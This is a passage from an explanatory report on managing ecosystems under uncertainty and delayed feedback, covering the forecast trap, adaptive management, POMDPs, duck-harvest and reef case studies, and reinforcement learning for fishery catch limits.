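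The last section showed that information can never have a negative value because the owner can ignore it, but that result assumes that the truth is among the possibilities the owner considers. Here the manager updates correctly between two models that are both wrong, and the evidence favours the one with the worse policy. Near-certainty in a model therefore means only that it fits the evidence better than the other models considered. The next section covers how to update such beliefs.

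#### Detecting the trap and getting out

The draft's equations suggest that a careful manager could notice the trouble, although Boettiger thinks there would be little sign of it because stocks and catches keep matching the forecasts. At a stock of 5, the accurate model predicts 6.25 the next year, while the true average is about 5.63. Any single year falls within the model's error range, but over many years the average catch is only half what the model predicted. An AI adviser should therefore test whether its errors keep falling in the same direction, as well as whether each observation is inside the expected range.

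Another option is to try an action that no model recommends. If the manager cut the catch and let the stock rise to 8, the stock would grow about twice as fast as the accurate model predicts. This reduces the catch for a few years, and in other systems the same kind of experiment could be dangerous. A manager can also include models with very different shapes, or look for a policy that performs acceptably under all of them. Boettiger mentions rules that need no forecast, such as raising the catch slightly when the stock has grown and lowering it slightly otherwise.

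Boettiger accepts that these simulations can't show how common the trap is. He expects it more often where the system is complex, the manager sees only part of it and few actions are available, all of which are normal in conservation. In a real fishery, though, nobody would know that the crude model had the right peak, and a manager would have no reason to trust a model that predicts 16 when the answer is 9.6. The trap is therefore a reason to check each model on the quantity that the decision depends on, such as the stock size at which growth peaks, rather than a reason to prefer bad forecasts.

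Schindler and Hilborn (2015), in *Prediction, precaution, and policy under global change*, warn that even modestly complicated ecological models can match data for the wrong reasons, so the usual validation is too reassuring. They add that the best short-term forecasts typically come from models that don't represent ecological mechanisms. Such a model may predict next year's fish stock well under the current catch limit but be no guide to what would happen under a very different one.

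### Which futures count

Methods that avoid probabilities still depend on which futures the analyst includes. If the very dry future is left out of the floodplain table, full planting has the smallest maximum regret, at 5. An analyst might have a good reason to drop that future, such as the poor forecasting record of the climate model behind it. But Boettiger notes that when models are selected on forecast skill alone, minimising regret is just as vulnerable to the forecast trap as maximising expected value.

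Counting the futures in which a plan meets its goal also gives each future the same weight. Suppose plan A meets its goal in 90% of moderate futures and 10% of dry ones, while plan B does so in 60% and 50%. If half the futures are dry, B is more robust, by 55% to 50%. If only 30% are dry, A is more robust, by 66% to 57%. A robustness score is therefore an average over a mix of futures that someone chose, and that mix acts as a set of probabilities even when it isn't described as one.

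That mix can hide a pessimistic view. An agency that chooses staged planting while believing in an 80% chance of a wet climate is acting as if the chance were below 61%. It may have a good reason, such as being unable to accept the loss of its groundwater. But it should state that reason, because otherwise a set of futures full of droughts can make an overcautious plan look like a neutral finding, which in environmental decisions can mean a false wait. A set of mild futures makes a risky plan look safe.

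The Colorado study handles this fairly well. Its final version groups results by how dry the next ten years are, from conditions like the recent average to droughts far worse than any on record. A reader who thinks the worst group is implausible can ignore it and see what changes. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) also recalculates robustness under different assumptions about upstream water demand.

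The futures must also last long enough, because a plan can look robust if the simulation ends before the damage starts. In *Reconciling short- and long-term predictions for ecosystem management*, Magnani, Baudena and colleagues recommend setting the time horizon by the slowest process that matters, such as the lifespan of the longest-lived species. Eucalyptus trees can live for more than 200 years, but predictions for Mediterranean plantations generally cover a century at most. Detailed models become unreliable over such long periods, so Magnani and colleagues suggest using simpler ones to predict the direction of change.

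### What AI adds, and where it misleads

AI can make the simulations much faster. An emulator is a model, often a neural network, trained to imitate a slow simulator. Suppose a simulator takes an hour per run and an agency wants to test six plans in 1,200 futures each. The runs would take 7,200 hours, or 300 days, on one machine. The agency could instead run 500 cases in three weeks, train an emulator on them and estimate the remaining results in minutes.

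However, an emulator is least reliable where it has few examples, usually in the extreme futures where plans tend to fail. The agency should use the original simulator to rerun the worst cases and those close to a threshold. Even a perfect emulator reproduces the simulator's mistakes. Ten thousand runs of the accurate fish model would all point to a stock of about 5, and so many runs would make the wrong answer look well tested.

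AI can also search for the mildest drought that would make a plan fail, rather than sampling futures at random, or combine two conditions that an analyst wouldn't think to test together. Software can help people find better plans too. By November 2025, 791 people had registered for the Bureau of Reclamation's public web tool and created 356 operating strategies for the river. The tool had a major role in shaping parts of one of the official alternatives.

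Language models can generate scenarios that no simulator contains, such as a farmers' revolt or a change in the law. In *Agentic World Analysis (AWA)*, Zeng, Voinov and colleagues (2026) built a system in which AI agents play the stakeholders and a panel of experts. The agents look up evidence, argue about what would happen over the next few years, and then continue from the result, which produces a branching tree of scenarios. The system can use existing simulation models but doesn't need them.

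Zeng and colleagues tried the method on the Dutch nitrogen crisis, a conflict over nitrogen pollution, much of it from livestock farming, that damages protected natural areas. It produced two pathways from 2026 to 2041. Both assume that the public will mostly reject measures to reduce nitrogen. They differ in how the country monitors nitrogen and, as a result, in how well restoration goes. The shared assumption may be right, but neither pathway shows what would happen if the public accepted the measures. The pathways were evaluated on qualities such as logical coherence, and these don't show whether a pathway is likely to happen.

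Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that such agents can mislead and pass on errors, and they want every step to be open to inspection. Inspection helps with a faulty source or a gap in the reasoning, but it doesn't make the agents independent of one another. If ten agents run on the same language model, their agreement may reflect one set of training data, so an analyst shouldn't count it as ten opinions or turn it into a probability. It is safer to let the agents suggest possible futures and plans, have people who know the place add any that are missing, and then test the plans against all the futures in several different models.

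## Learning from results that arrive late

In Boettiger's simulated fishery, one survey changed the manager's mind almost completely. Real surveys usually give much weaker evidence, and in slow systems it comes years after the decision it concerns. Managers can still use such evidence to make better decisions through adaptive management, though few projects have done so.

### The procedure

An adaptive programme repeats these steps each time it makes a decision:

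1. Write down two or more rival models of how the system responds to each possible action.
2. Give each model a weight, which is the probability that it is the right one. Without evidence, the weights start equal.
3. Choose the action with the highest expected value under the current weights.
4. Record what each model predicts for that action.
5. Survey the system, then update by Bayes' rule: multiply each weight by the probability that its model gave to the survey result, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
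6. Choose again with the new weights.

Many agencies leave out the first step, which is to write down hypotheses and a rule for what will change if the results are a surprise. Johnson and Pine describe restoration programmes that call themselves adaptive but have neither, so years later the programmes have data but have learned nothing from it.

Step 5 carries evidence forward from one year to the next. Johnson and Pine prefer this to testing each year's data separately, because a series of surveys can settle a question that no single survey could.

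### What delay costs

Suppose two models start at even odds and each survey favours the true one by 1.5 to 1. The odds multiply, so after n surveys they are 1.5ⁿ to 1. Reaching 95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1, which takes eight surveys. Now suppose an action taken in year 1 has no visible effect until the survey in year 11.

| Informative surveys | Odds for the true model | Confidence | Year, with no delay | Year, with a ten-year delay |
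|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% | 1 | 11 |
| 4 | 5 to 1 | 84% | 4 | 14 |
| 8 | 26 to 1 | 96% | 8 | 18 |

By the verdict in year 18, the manager has acted 18 times, but the evidence covers only the first eight actions. If the evidence shows that the action does harm, the effects of the other ten are still to come.

Eight surveys is also only a typical figure. If errors are normally distributed and the two models' predictions differ by 0.9 standard deviations, a survey favours the correct model by 1.5 to 1 on average, but about a third of surveys favour the wrong one. After eight surveys, the chance of having reached 95% confidence is only slightly better than even. Reaching it with a nine-in-ten chance takes about 20 surveys, the last of which arrives around year 30 because of the delay.

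In the fishery from the first section, the stock could fall below its threshold in six years. A manager who insisted on 95% confidence before acting would probably act too late, even if every effect appeared immediately. Where waiting can cause a permanent loss, the manager has to act on weaker evidence.

### Passive and active learning

A passive learner follows the steps above and treats any information from the surveys as a by-product, whereas an active learner chooses actions partly for the information they will provide.

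Suppose a dam manager has two models and can release either a mild or a strong flow. The mild flow is worth 10 a year under both models, while the strong flow is worth 14 a year if the first model is right and 4 if the second is. At even odds the strong flow averages 9, so a passive learner chooses the mild one. Both models predict the same result for the mild flow, so the odds never change and the manager keeps choosing it. An active learner releases the strong flow for a while, accepting an average of 9 a year to find out which model is right, and then uses the better flow, which averages 12 a year.

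If the result arrives after one year, the experiment is worth running at any discount factor above one third. If the strong flow has to run for ten years before its effect shows, the manager gives up 1 a year for ten years and gains 2 a year after that, so the experiment is worth running only if the discount factor is above about 0.90. Delay can therefore make experiments look not worth running to an agency that discounts the future steeply.

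Bolder actions also produce stronger evidence. If an action doubles the gap between the two predictions, each survey gives four times as much evidence on a logarithmic scale, so two surveys give as much as eight would have otherwise. With the ten-year delay, the result then comes in year 12 instead of year 18. No experiment can shorten the delay itself, and some experiments are dangerous. Doubling the catch would reveal a lot about a fish stock that may be close to collapse, but it could also cause the collapse. Closing the fishery for two years could be informative too, though the fleet would lose income.

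#### How a POMDP combines the two

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) can work out when an experiment is worth its cost. Let b be the manager's belief, meaning the probability of each possible state. The value of the best policy from that belief is

V(b) = maxₐ [ r(b, a) + γ Σₒ P(o | b, a) V(b′) ]

where a is an action, r its expected reward now, γ the discount factor, o a possible observation and b′ the belief after seeing it. The first term is the immediate return. The second includes the benefit of knowing more, because different actions lead to different later beliefs. A passive learner plans as if b′ will be the same as b.

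*A primer on partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs)* (Chadès, Pascal and colleagues, 2021) uses a small population of Sumatran tigers as an example. The population's chance of dying out is 10% a year without protection and about 6% with it. If managers could always tell whether any tigers were left, the best plan would be to protect them until they died out and then stop. But tigers are hard to see, so the model adds a third action, a camera survey. Surveying costs 10.8 units a year, compared with 18.8 for protection, but doesn't lower the risk of extinction. As years pass without a sighting, managers have to decide when to switch from protecting to surveying, and when to stop both.

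When the hidden state includes which model is right, as in the fishery, the POMDP's solution includes experimenting whenever the expected improvement in later decisions exceeds what is lost by experimenting. It can't correct for a set of models that are all wrong, as the forecast trap showed. POMDPs are also hard to solve. *Partial observability and management of ecological systems* (Williams and Brown, 2022) reports that most managers handle imperfect observation ad hoc or ignore it.

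### Ways to learn sooner

The easiest remedy is to use more of the data an agency already has. Fackler, Pacifici and colleagues (2014), in *Efficient Use of Information in Adaptive Management*, point out that adaptive programmes have learned from only a very small part of the available information. They extended the POMDP to use more of it and applied the extended model to hiking near golden eagle nests.

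#### Early indicators

An early indicator is a measurement a manager can take soon that should predict the late result. Suppose a release of young fish leads to a lasting population with probability 0.9 under one model and 0.3 under another. Seeing a lasting population after ten years would favour the first model by 3 to 1. If a count of juveniles in year two agrees with the final outcome 70% of the time, a good count favours the first model by only about 1.6 to 1 (0.66 to 0.42). But good counts from two or three separate releases would provide about as much evidence as the late result, eight years sooner.

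The difficulty is that nobody can estimate the 70% without following some releases to the end. Medical researchers have the same problem but far more cases. According to Berry Consultants' *Fighting time in adaptive clinical trials with longitudinal and predictive modeling*, they can use a trial's statistical model to learn whether an early marker predicts the later outcome, and hold off on changes if it doesn't. An agency making its first release has no completed cases to use for checking an early marker this way.

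An intervention can also change the indicator without changing the outcome. A hatchery that releases more juveniles raises the juvenile count directly, whether or not any of the fish survive to breed. Foresters similarly misjudged fire suppression for decades because they relied on the area burned each year. A safer indicator measures a later step towards the goal, such as the share of released fish still alive after three years. The agency also has to keep measuring the final outcome, or it will never find out if the indicator is wrong.

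#### More sites and staggered starts

An agency that treats eight similar lakes gets eight results a year, but these results are rarely independent, because a drought affects all the lakes. If they were independent, the verdict in the worked example would come in year 11 instead of year 18. If the correlation between the lakes' results in any one year is 0.5, the eight lakes provide only as much information as 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.5), or about 1.8, independent lakes, and the verdict comes in year 15. Leaving some lakes untreated recovers some of the lost information, because a drought lowers the results in both groups and comparing them cancels out its effect. This isn't possible when cooling the whole climate with aerosols, because there is no untreated climate for comparison.

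Starting treatment at the lakes in different years helps to separate the effects of the intervention from those of one unusual year. It can also let the agency stop before it has treated every lake, but only if the gaps are long enough for early results to arrive. If the agency starts treating one new lake a year, it will have started on all eight before it sees the first ten-year result.

#### Stop rules

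Managers should write the rule for stopping a programme before the first action, when nobody's reputation depends on the programme yet. The rule should specify the measurement, the value that ends the programme, the person who must act and what happens next. It also needs a date by which the programme ends if the evidence is still unclear.

Testing for harm every year raises the risk of a false alarm. If each test has a 5% chance of one, the chance of at least one in 18 years is about 60%. A rule based on the running odds between two models limits this risk. If the models start at even odds and one of them is true, the chance that the odds ever reach 19 to 1 in favour of the wrong one is at most 1 in 19, no matter how many surveys follow.

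The rule can treat the two errors differently. An agency might stop a release once it is 70% confident that the release is harmful, but expand it only once it is 95% confident that the release is safe. For a species that is dying out, the agency might reverse those standards, because mistakenly stopping the rescue could not be undone.

### Thirty years of duck hunting rules

The United States has managed duck hunting adaptively since 1995. Each year, government biologists count ducks and ponds, mostly from the air, and managers choose among a few standard sets of hunting rules, from "restrictive" to "liberal". For mallards in the middle of the continent, the programme began with four models, one for each combination of answers to two disputed questions. The first is whether hunting deaths add to other deaths or mostly replace them, because the remaining ducks then survive better. The second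 is whether breeding success falls strongly or only weakly as ducks become crowded.

The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service gave the four models equal weight in 1995. The table compares those weights with the weights in its *AHM Report 2005* (2005) and those after the 2019 survey.

| Hypothesis | 1995 | 2005 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowding affects breeding only weakly | 50% | 91% | Over 99% |
| Hunting deaths add to other deaths | 50% | 58% | 72% |

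The evidence settled the dispute about crowding, but over 24 years the odds that hunting deaths add to other deaths rose only from even to about 2.6 to 1. At that average pace, reaching 95% confidence would take about 75 years from 1995, even with a new survey nearly every year.

One likely reason is that the rules hardly changed. Brett Leach of the Arkansas Game and Fish Commission said that the season had stayed at a liberal 60 days throughout the record since 1995, whether duck counts were high or low. The number of ponds varied widely over that time, so the record contains much more evidence about wet and dry years than about hunting. Ducks Unlimited's *Waterfowl season outlook* reports that experts blame drought and lost wetlands for falling duck numbers, and reject claims that modern hunting rules are responsible. The experts may well be right, but a period of shorter seasons would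 have tested the claim more directly.

Passive learning may still have been the sensible choice. If a liberal season is best under all four models, knowing which model is right would not change the decision, and an experiment with short seasons would be a large loss for hunters with no benefit.

The weights favouring the leading hypotheses should also be treated with some caution. *Evaluating mallard adaptive management models time series* tested the updating method on simulated duck populations generated by known models. In certain situations, the method favoured additive hunting deaths and weak crowding effects, the two hypotheses that lead in the real programme, even when a different model had generated the data. All four models also underestimated the change in duck numbers from 1998 to 1999, and the Service thinks they may be missing an important factor.

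The programme has kept changing. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2024) describes a single model for these mallards that estimates the strength of both effects, replacing the four fixed models. Managers also found that their original goal, the largest sustainable harvest, poorly reflected what hunters wanted, which was to take part and enjoy it. Johnson and Pine call this "double-loop learning", because it revises the goals and assumptions as well as the action. Updating the model weights could not have revealed the problem, because all the models were used to pursue the same poorly chosen goal.

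Two threats remain, missing data and change in the system itself. The pandemic stopped the main surveys in 2020 and 2021, and the predicted mallard population for 2021 had a standard error of 1.43 million birds, compared with 0.25 million for the 2024 survey. Change in the system is a problem because Bayes' rule, used in the ordinary way, assumes that the true model stays the same, so a survey from 1998 counts as much as one from last year. A warming climate may make the older evidence misleading. Runge and Ashander (2023) found that, in theory, the best policy can adjust for such changes before they appear in the counts. They recommend studying the same question for systems that managers survey less than once a year, where a ten-year-old result might describe conditions that no longer exist.

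### A river, a bay and a reef

Most adaptive programmes face harder problems than the duck programme does. *Bridging adaptive management and reinforcement learning for more robust decisions* (Chapman, Xu and colleagues, 2023) compares the duck programme with two others. It classifies all three as passive learning and lists delayed feedback among the difficulties of each.

The first is the Tallapoosa River in Alabama, where R.L. Harris Dam generates hydropower above a species-rich stretch of river. For nearly a decade, the US Geological Survey monitored the river each year and used the results to look for better flows. The programme had to consider wildlife, water temperature, recreation and the dam's revenue, but its formal model had only three states and four possible flow schedules. People still disagree about the best way to run the dam. Chapman and colleagues ask whether a more realistic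 model would have captured the trade-offs better. It might have helped with questions such as how a flow affects water temperature, but it could not have determined how much recreation is worth compared with rare fish.

The second is Delaware Bay on the Atlantic coast, where migrating shorebirds called red knots feed on horseshoe crab eggs. The crab harvest grew in the 1990s, shorebird numbers fell steeply, and the regional fisheries commission began to limit the harvest. The proposed adaptive plans cover both species but compare only two models of the birds and the harvest. Horseshoe crabs take about ten years to mature, so extra eggs laid this year add no breeding adults until then.

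#### When to stop developing a reef technology

The Great Barrier Reef raises a different kind of delayed decision, which is how long to keep funding a technology that may never work. Luz Pascal of Queensland University of Technology (QUT) and colleagues treated this as an adaptive management problem in *Developing new technologies to protect ecosystems* (*PNAS*, 2025). It is uncertain both whether development will succeed and whether the finished technology will help the reef. They found a time limit after which the money should go elsewhere. For the reef, this limit ranges from 0 to 45 years, depending on how confident people are that the technology will be effective (QUT, 2025).

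A simplified example with invented numbers shows how a funder's initial confidence can determine when they give up. Suppose a workable technology has a 10% chance of being finished in any year, while an unworkable one never is. Each year without success makes it less likely that the technology is workable. If funders give up when their confidence falls to 11%, one who starts at 50% stops after 20 years, one who starts at 90% stops after about 41 years, and one who starts at 10% never begins. Experts who have spent their careers on a technology are likely to start with high confidence.

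*Planning research and development in poor data and urgent decision-making contexts*, an earlier conference abstract by Pascal, Adams and colleagues, estimates the value of learning in this problem. Removing the uncertainty would improve outcomes by 20% on average, and by up to 50%. The adaptive plan did better than non-adaptive ones in 70% of the scenarios, with an average gain of 11%. These results suggest that adaptive planning is worth trying, but they come from simulations in which the planners' assumptions about the possible outcomes are correct by construction, so a real programme might gain less.

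### Why so few programmes succeed

Only a few projects have used adaptive management to deliver better outcomes, despite decades of support from scientists and governments, according to Månsson, Eriksson and colleagues in *Understanding and overcoming obstacles in adaptive management*. *Four conservation challenges and a synthesis* likewise concludes that the use of adaptive management lags behind the available techniques.

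Researchers disagree about the reason. Johnson and Pine blame institutions. They cite Carl Walters, a founder of the method, who argued in 1997 and 2007 that modelling tools were available but agencies avoided experiments, underfunded monitoring and lacked leaders willing to see a difficult programme through. Managers have good reasons to act this way, because an experiment makes their uncertainty public and its benefits may come after they have left. Chapman and colleagues put more weight on technical limits, arguing that managers often depart from the formal recommendations because the models leave out too much of the real problem.

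Månsson and colleagues counted the obstacles described in 65 papers on wildlife management. Of the obstacles with empirical support, 73% concerned the adaptive process itself, 14% law and governance, and 13% the ecosystem. The 73% is weak evidence for the technical explanation, because the "process" group includes money, staffing, leadership and agency culture. The group also contains 11 of the review's 16 subcategories, so it would have received 69% if the obstacles had been spread evenly among them. The percentages are therefore little help in judging which cause matters most.

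Two European goose species provide a better test, because the same international platform supports the management of both with data and population models. Managers have put the plan for the pink-footed goose into practice, and its numbers are approaching the target. The barnacle goose was once rare but is now the most abundant goose in Europe, and it damages crops. Managers have learned what they needed to know about its numbers, but its legal protection still prevents them from setting a goal to reduce it.

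The same problem took a political form on the Missouri River. Johnson and Pine report that a formal committee gave the people affected a voice in the river's recovery plan, and that independent scientific review built some trust. Some members still worked outside the committee to restrict what the plan could do.

These cases favour the institutional explanation, at least where results arrive yearly. The duck programme has lasted with quite simple models because it has a clear legal authority, a regular survey and a decision that somebody must make every year. But a ten-year delay would cause trouble even for a well-run agency. In the worked example, the manager who started the programme would need to stay for 18 years to see the result.

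### Which causes AI can remove

AI can help most with the technical causes.

| Cause of failure | What AI can do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring is slow or expensive | Count animals and analyse the results faster | Make slow effects appear sooner |
| Staff can't build or solve the models | Build more models and find approximate solutions | Guarantee that one of the models is right |
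| Staff leave and records are lost | Keep every prediction, weight and stop rule in one log | Make a new manager follow them |
| Managers avoid experiments | Estimate what an experiment would cost and reveal | Take the blame for a poor result |
| Laws or conflicts prevent a change | Show what the delay is costing | Change the law or settle a dispute about values |

Faster analysis is already useful where an action has quick effects. On the Great Barrier Reef, a control programme removes crown-of-thorns starfish, which eat coral. *From Business Intelligence to Conservation Intelligence* describes how developers adapted commercial business software to analyse the programme's data in near real time and support its decisions. The programme existed before the software, however, and Matthews describes how it started with simple direct action and added new parts step by step.

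Removing a technical obstacle may also achieve little. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service can't yet calculate a single best policy for its western, central and eastern duck populations because the computation is too difficult, but its preliminary analyses suggest that managing them separately would work almost as well. Paperwork may have been a bigger burden. Under the old system, the Service published at least four rulemaking documents a year, and the final rule came out on average seven days before the season opened. The Service's *Process for Authorizing Seasonal Migratory Game Bird Hunting* (2026) replaces that system with a memorandum every three years, or sooner if the decision rules call for a change. Surveys and harvest decisions remain yearly, but the programme becomes easier to run without any new AI.

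AI could also worsen the problem of misleading early indicators. A system that retrains every night on such an indicator would update itself more than 3,600 times before the first ten-year result arrived, becoming steadily more confident in the wrong action. Its developers should therefore record separately how well it predicts the indicator and how well it predicts the final outcome. Until some final outcomes are known, the stop rule should limit how far the system can move from the original plan.

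## Training a decision policy in a simulator

In the worked example with a ten-year delay, a manager got eight useful results in eighteen years. Reinforcement learning (RL) needs far more results than that. One fishing policy described below was trained on 6 million simulated years, which took a graphics processor just under two hours.

A policy trained on the real system would also have to make bad decisions there to learn that they are bad. For this reason, Kristjansen, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Gate Control*, used a digital twin to train a controller for the 14 gates between the North Sea and Ringkøbing Fjord in Denmark. Too much water in the fjord floods homes, and too little dries out birds' nesting sites.

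### The training loop

For a fishery, training works like this:

1. The simulator holds the true state, such as the number of fish of each age, and the equations that carry it forward a year.
2. It produces an observation, such as a survey with realistic errors.
3. The policy, usually a neural network, turns the observation into a catch limit.
4. The simulator applies the limit, moves forward a year and returns a reward, such as the value of the catch.
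5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the episode ends, perhaps after 100 years or when no fish are left.
6. The training algorithm adjusts the network so that choices followed by high total rewards become more likely. The simulator resets and a new episode begins.

The policy's first choices are close to random. After thousands of episodes, the developer stops adjusting the policy and tests it in new episodes. Everything it has learned about fish comes from the simulator, and it has been trained only to maximize the reward.

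### Why delay makes training hard

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which actions led to a reward. If a fish stock collapses in year 40, any of the 40 annual catch limits could have contributed, though most may have been harmless. The algorithm has to compare many episodes to find out which ones mattered. Suppose one good decision in year 3 adds 5 to an episode's total reward, while chance makes the totals vary with a standard deviation of 25. It takes about 200 episodes with that decision and 200 without it before the difference is twice its standard error. A longer delay usually increases the number of episodes needed, because more chance events come between the decision and its result.

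Many algorithms train a second network alongside the policy, called a critic, to predict the total future reward from the current observation. If the critic has learned that plenty of young fish lead to good catches later, the algorithm can credit a low catch limit as soon as the young fish appear. This works only if the observation reflects the number of young fish. A critic that receives only the total weight of the stock will largely miss a big group of young fish, because they weigh almost nothing.

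Giving credit to each step may help less than it first seems to. *Beyond Expected Value* (Quintero Ossa, Silvestro and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of training CAPTAIN, a tool for choosing nature reserves, on 583 marine species around New Zealand. The policy could protect 17,000 cells of sea. The original algorithm tests slightly altered copies of the policy over whole episodes and moves towards the copies with the best totals, so it doesn't identify which choices mattered. The new one, Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO), uses a critic to evaluate each step. PPO left no species in the projected "endangered" category, compared with four under the original algorithm.

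But PPO had chosen 50 cells at a time, while the original had chosen 1,000. When the original also chose 50 at a time, it left no endangered species either, though training took about 58 hours instead of 19. Most of the ecological improvement therefore came from choosing fewer cells at a time, and PPO's advantage was faster training. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences between them mean little.

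For some slow goals, training barely improves a policy. *BoreaRL* (Dsouza, Ofosu and colleagues, 2025) presents a simulator of northern forests in which a policy decides each year how many trees to add or remove and what share should be conifers. Policies rewarded for storing carbon improved quickly, but those rewarded for keeping permafrost frozen hardly improved. Delay is a plausible reason, since deep soil warms slowly. Another possible reason is that dense conifers both cool and warm the soil. They keep snow off the ground, which lets the winter cold in, but they also absorb more heat in summer.

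Developers can add small early rewards for progress towards a distant goal, a technique called reward shaping. As with any early indicator, the measure being rewarded can improve without bringing the goal closer. No equipment counts the fish that swim through the Danish gates, so the coastal authority judges migration by how long the gates stay open. A controller trained on that measure scores well by keeping the gates open, whether or not any fish pass.

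#### What the discount factor hides

Even perfect credit assignment can't help with a loss that discounting has made negligible. Suppose overfishing brings in an extra 1 a year for fifty years and then causes a single loss of 100.

| Discount factor per year | Extra catch, in today's value | Loss, in today's value | Net result of overfishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 39.5 | 60.5 | −21.0 |
| 0.95 | 18.5 | 7.7 | +10.8 |
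| 0.90 | 9.9 | 0.5 | +9.4 |

A perfectly trained policy would avoid overfishing with a discount factor of 0.99 but overfish with one of 0.95. The change happens at about 0.976. With a discount factor of 0, only the current year counts. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) includes a simulated fishery whose manager counts only the current year, takes 50% more than the largest sustainable catch every year, and wipes out the fish in about fifteen years.

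The discount factor applies to each step of the simulator, which may not be a year. RL software often defaults to 0.99. With monthly steps, a loss fifty years away is 600 steps away, so a factor of 0.99 gives it 0.24% of its full weight, compared with 60.5% for yearly steps. A monthly simulator needs a factor of about 0.9992 to match 0.99 a year. The 340 steps in the New Zealand study have no calendar dates, so a discount factor there can't be converted to a yearly rate.

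Episode length can also hide a loss. If every episode stops after 50 years, the policy is not penalized for catching every remaining fish in year 50, because the collapse in year 51 never occurs in training. Chapman and colleagues list episode length among the details that policies often overfit to.

### Early tests on a catch limit and a tipping point

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions* (Lapeyrolerie, Chapman and colleagues, 2021) made an early case for reinforcement learning in this field with two deliberately simple tests. The first was a catch limit problem whose known solution is to keep the stock at a fixed size and catch any surplus. The training algorithm received none of the equations, but over 100 simulated runs its policy earned as much as the best possible one, to within the noise.

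The policy kept slightly more fish in the sea than it needed to, and its catch limits were furthest from ideal when the stock was very large. Stocks that large rarely occurred in training, so mistakes there had almost no effect on its total reward. This is common in RL, so a manager should trust a policy less in unusual conditions. Lapeyrolerie and colleagues also compared the policy with real catches of Argentine hake from 1986 to 2014. The policy would have set lower limits throughout and eventually closed the fishery, although nobody can know whether the hake would have recovered.

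The second test had no known best answer. In it, an ecosystem's environment gets a little worse each year, and past a tipping point the ecosystem drops into a much less valuable state. To bring the ecosystem back, the manager has to improve the environment well beyond the level at which the collapse happened. The manager can pay to slow or reverse the decline, but doubling the effort costs four times as much.

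The baseline was a fixed rule that exactly offset each year's decline. Under that rule, random variation eventually pushed most of the 100 runs past the tipping point. The RL policy intervened heavily at the start and fell behind the fixed rule, then overtook it at around step 200. It kept the system a little further from the tipping point and usually intervened to rescue runs that crossed it anyway. In three runs, the damage was so severe that the policy stopped intervening.

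The fixed rule was a weak baseline because it prescribed the same action in good years and bad. A simple rule of spending more near the threshold might have done nearly as well as the trained policy. The gains also come very late, and a manager who makes yearly decisions with an annual discount factor of 0.95 would give almost no weight to gains two centuries away.

### Walleye in Alberta

*Using Machine Learning to Inform Harvest Control Rule Design* (Montealegre-Mora, Boettiger and colleagues, 2025) tests RL on a harder problem and against stronger competing methods. The problem is how to manage the harvest of walleye, a freshwater fish that anglers catch under special licences in about 30 lakes in Alberta, Canada. Walleye numbers depend on rare good years for young fish. The simulator tracks 20 age classes, and each year has a 2.5% chance of producing 10 to 30 times the usual number of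 young. Episodes last 1,000 years so that each contains about 25 of these good years.

The policy never receives the ages. It gets a survey of the stock's total weight with a typical error of 10%, and in one version it also gets the mean weight of a fish. Mean weight could matter because many small fish can weigh as much as a few large ones. The study scored policies on three goals, adding up the whole episode without discounting:

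- total catch
- steady catch, where each year's catch is raised to the power 0.6 so that one huge catch counts for less than several moderate ones
- trophy fishing, where only fish above the tenth age class count

Canada's standard precautionary rule bans fishing when the stock is low and allows a growing share of it to be caught as it recovers, up to a fixed maximum. The study tested the rule twice, first with thresholds set by the usual formula and then with thresholds and a maximum share optimized by computer search. Each rule ran for 500 episodes. Scores can be compared only within a column.

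| Rule | Total catch | Steady catch | Trophy fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's standard rule | 229 | 365 | 91 |
| Same rule, tuned by computer | 253 | 402 | 89 |
| Best constant share | 237 | 401 | 96 |
| RL, total weight only | 250 | 402 | 93 |
| RL, total weight and mean fish weight | 249 | 391 | 127 |

Both RL policies beat Canada's standard rule on total catch by about 9%, but tuning the standard rule gained 11%. A manager who wants a large catch could therefore get the whole improvement from a rule that can be drawn on one graph and that anglers can check. The tuned rule allows a catch of up to 63% of the fish, compared with 13% under the original. The gain would be very hard to confirm in a real lake, because chance alone changes the total catch by about as much over a thousand years.

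Information on mean fish weight helped only with trophy fishing, where it raised the score to 127, a third higher than under any other rule. After a pulse of young fish, the policy allowed little fishing for roughly 8 to 15 years while they grew, then took up to three quarters of the fish in short bursts. So RL can learn a policy that waits a decade for a result, at least in a simulator where it can train on the same problem thousands of times.

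The comparison doesn't show how much of that gain required RL, because none of the hand-designed rules used the fish's mean weight as an input. Carl Walters, a co-author of the study, had shown in 1969 that fishing in bursts can be best when a fishery can't avoid killing fish of all ages. A written rule to fish hard when the average fish is heavy might capture much of the benefit. The Quantitative Fisheries Center's briefing on the project, *Reinforcement Learning Informs Harvest Control Rule Design in Complex Fishery Settings*, concludes that RL did better when objectives were more complex, but that conclusion is based on only one complex objective.

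With steady catch as the goal, adding the second measurement, mean weight, made the result slightly worse. In principle this shouldn't happen, because the policy could ignore mean weight. But it didn't learn to do so in training, and errors in the weight measurements made the fishing rate jump around. The computer search for the tuned rule also missed a better option, since the tuned rule in the trophy column scored lower than the standard rule, which it could have copied exactly. An "optimised" policy is therefore the best one the search found, and may not be the best possible.

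### Whether RL can do without an agreed model

Chapman and colleagues argue that RL can avoid the search for a correct model, which has hindered adaptive management. An experienced manager who sees duck numbers fall sharply will lower the harvest without solving equations. "Model-free" RL algorithms learn in a similar way, from the results of past choices. A policy also has less to represent than a model, because it needs one action for each observation, whereas a model needs the probability of every possible next state under every possible action. This matters when several models fit the data equally well and more data may never distinguish them.

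For a fishery, the algorithm's training experience comes from a simulator, which is itself a model. The algorithm may not use the simulator's equations directly, but it learns their consequences. A policy trained in the "accurate" model from Boettiger's forecast trap would learn to fish the stock down to 5, just as ordinary optimisation does. Lapeyrolerie and colleagues accept that training in a simulator based on a single model is analogous to using the classical methods, which take the model as given.

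Reinforcement learning can train one policy on many rival simulators, so experts don't have to agree on a single one. It can also use simulators that are too complicated to solve with exact methods. But if all the simulators leave out an important process, the policy won't account for it either.

### The gap between simulator and field

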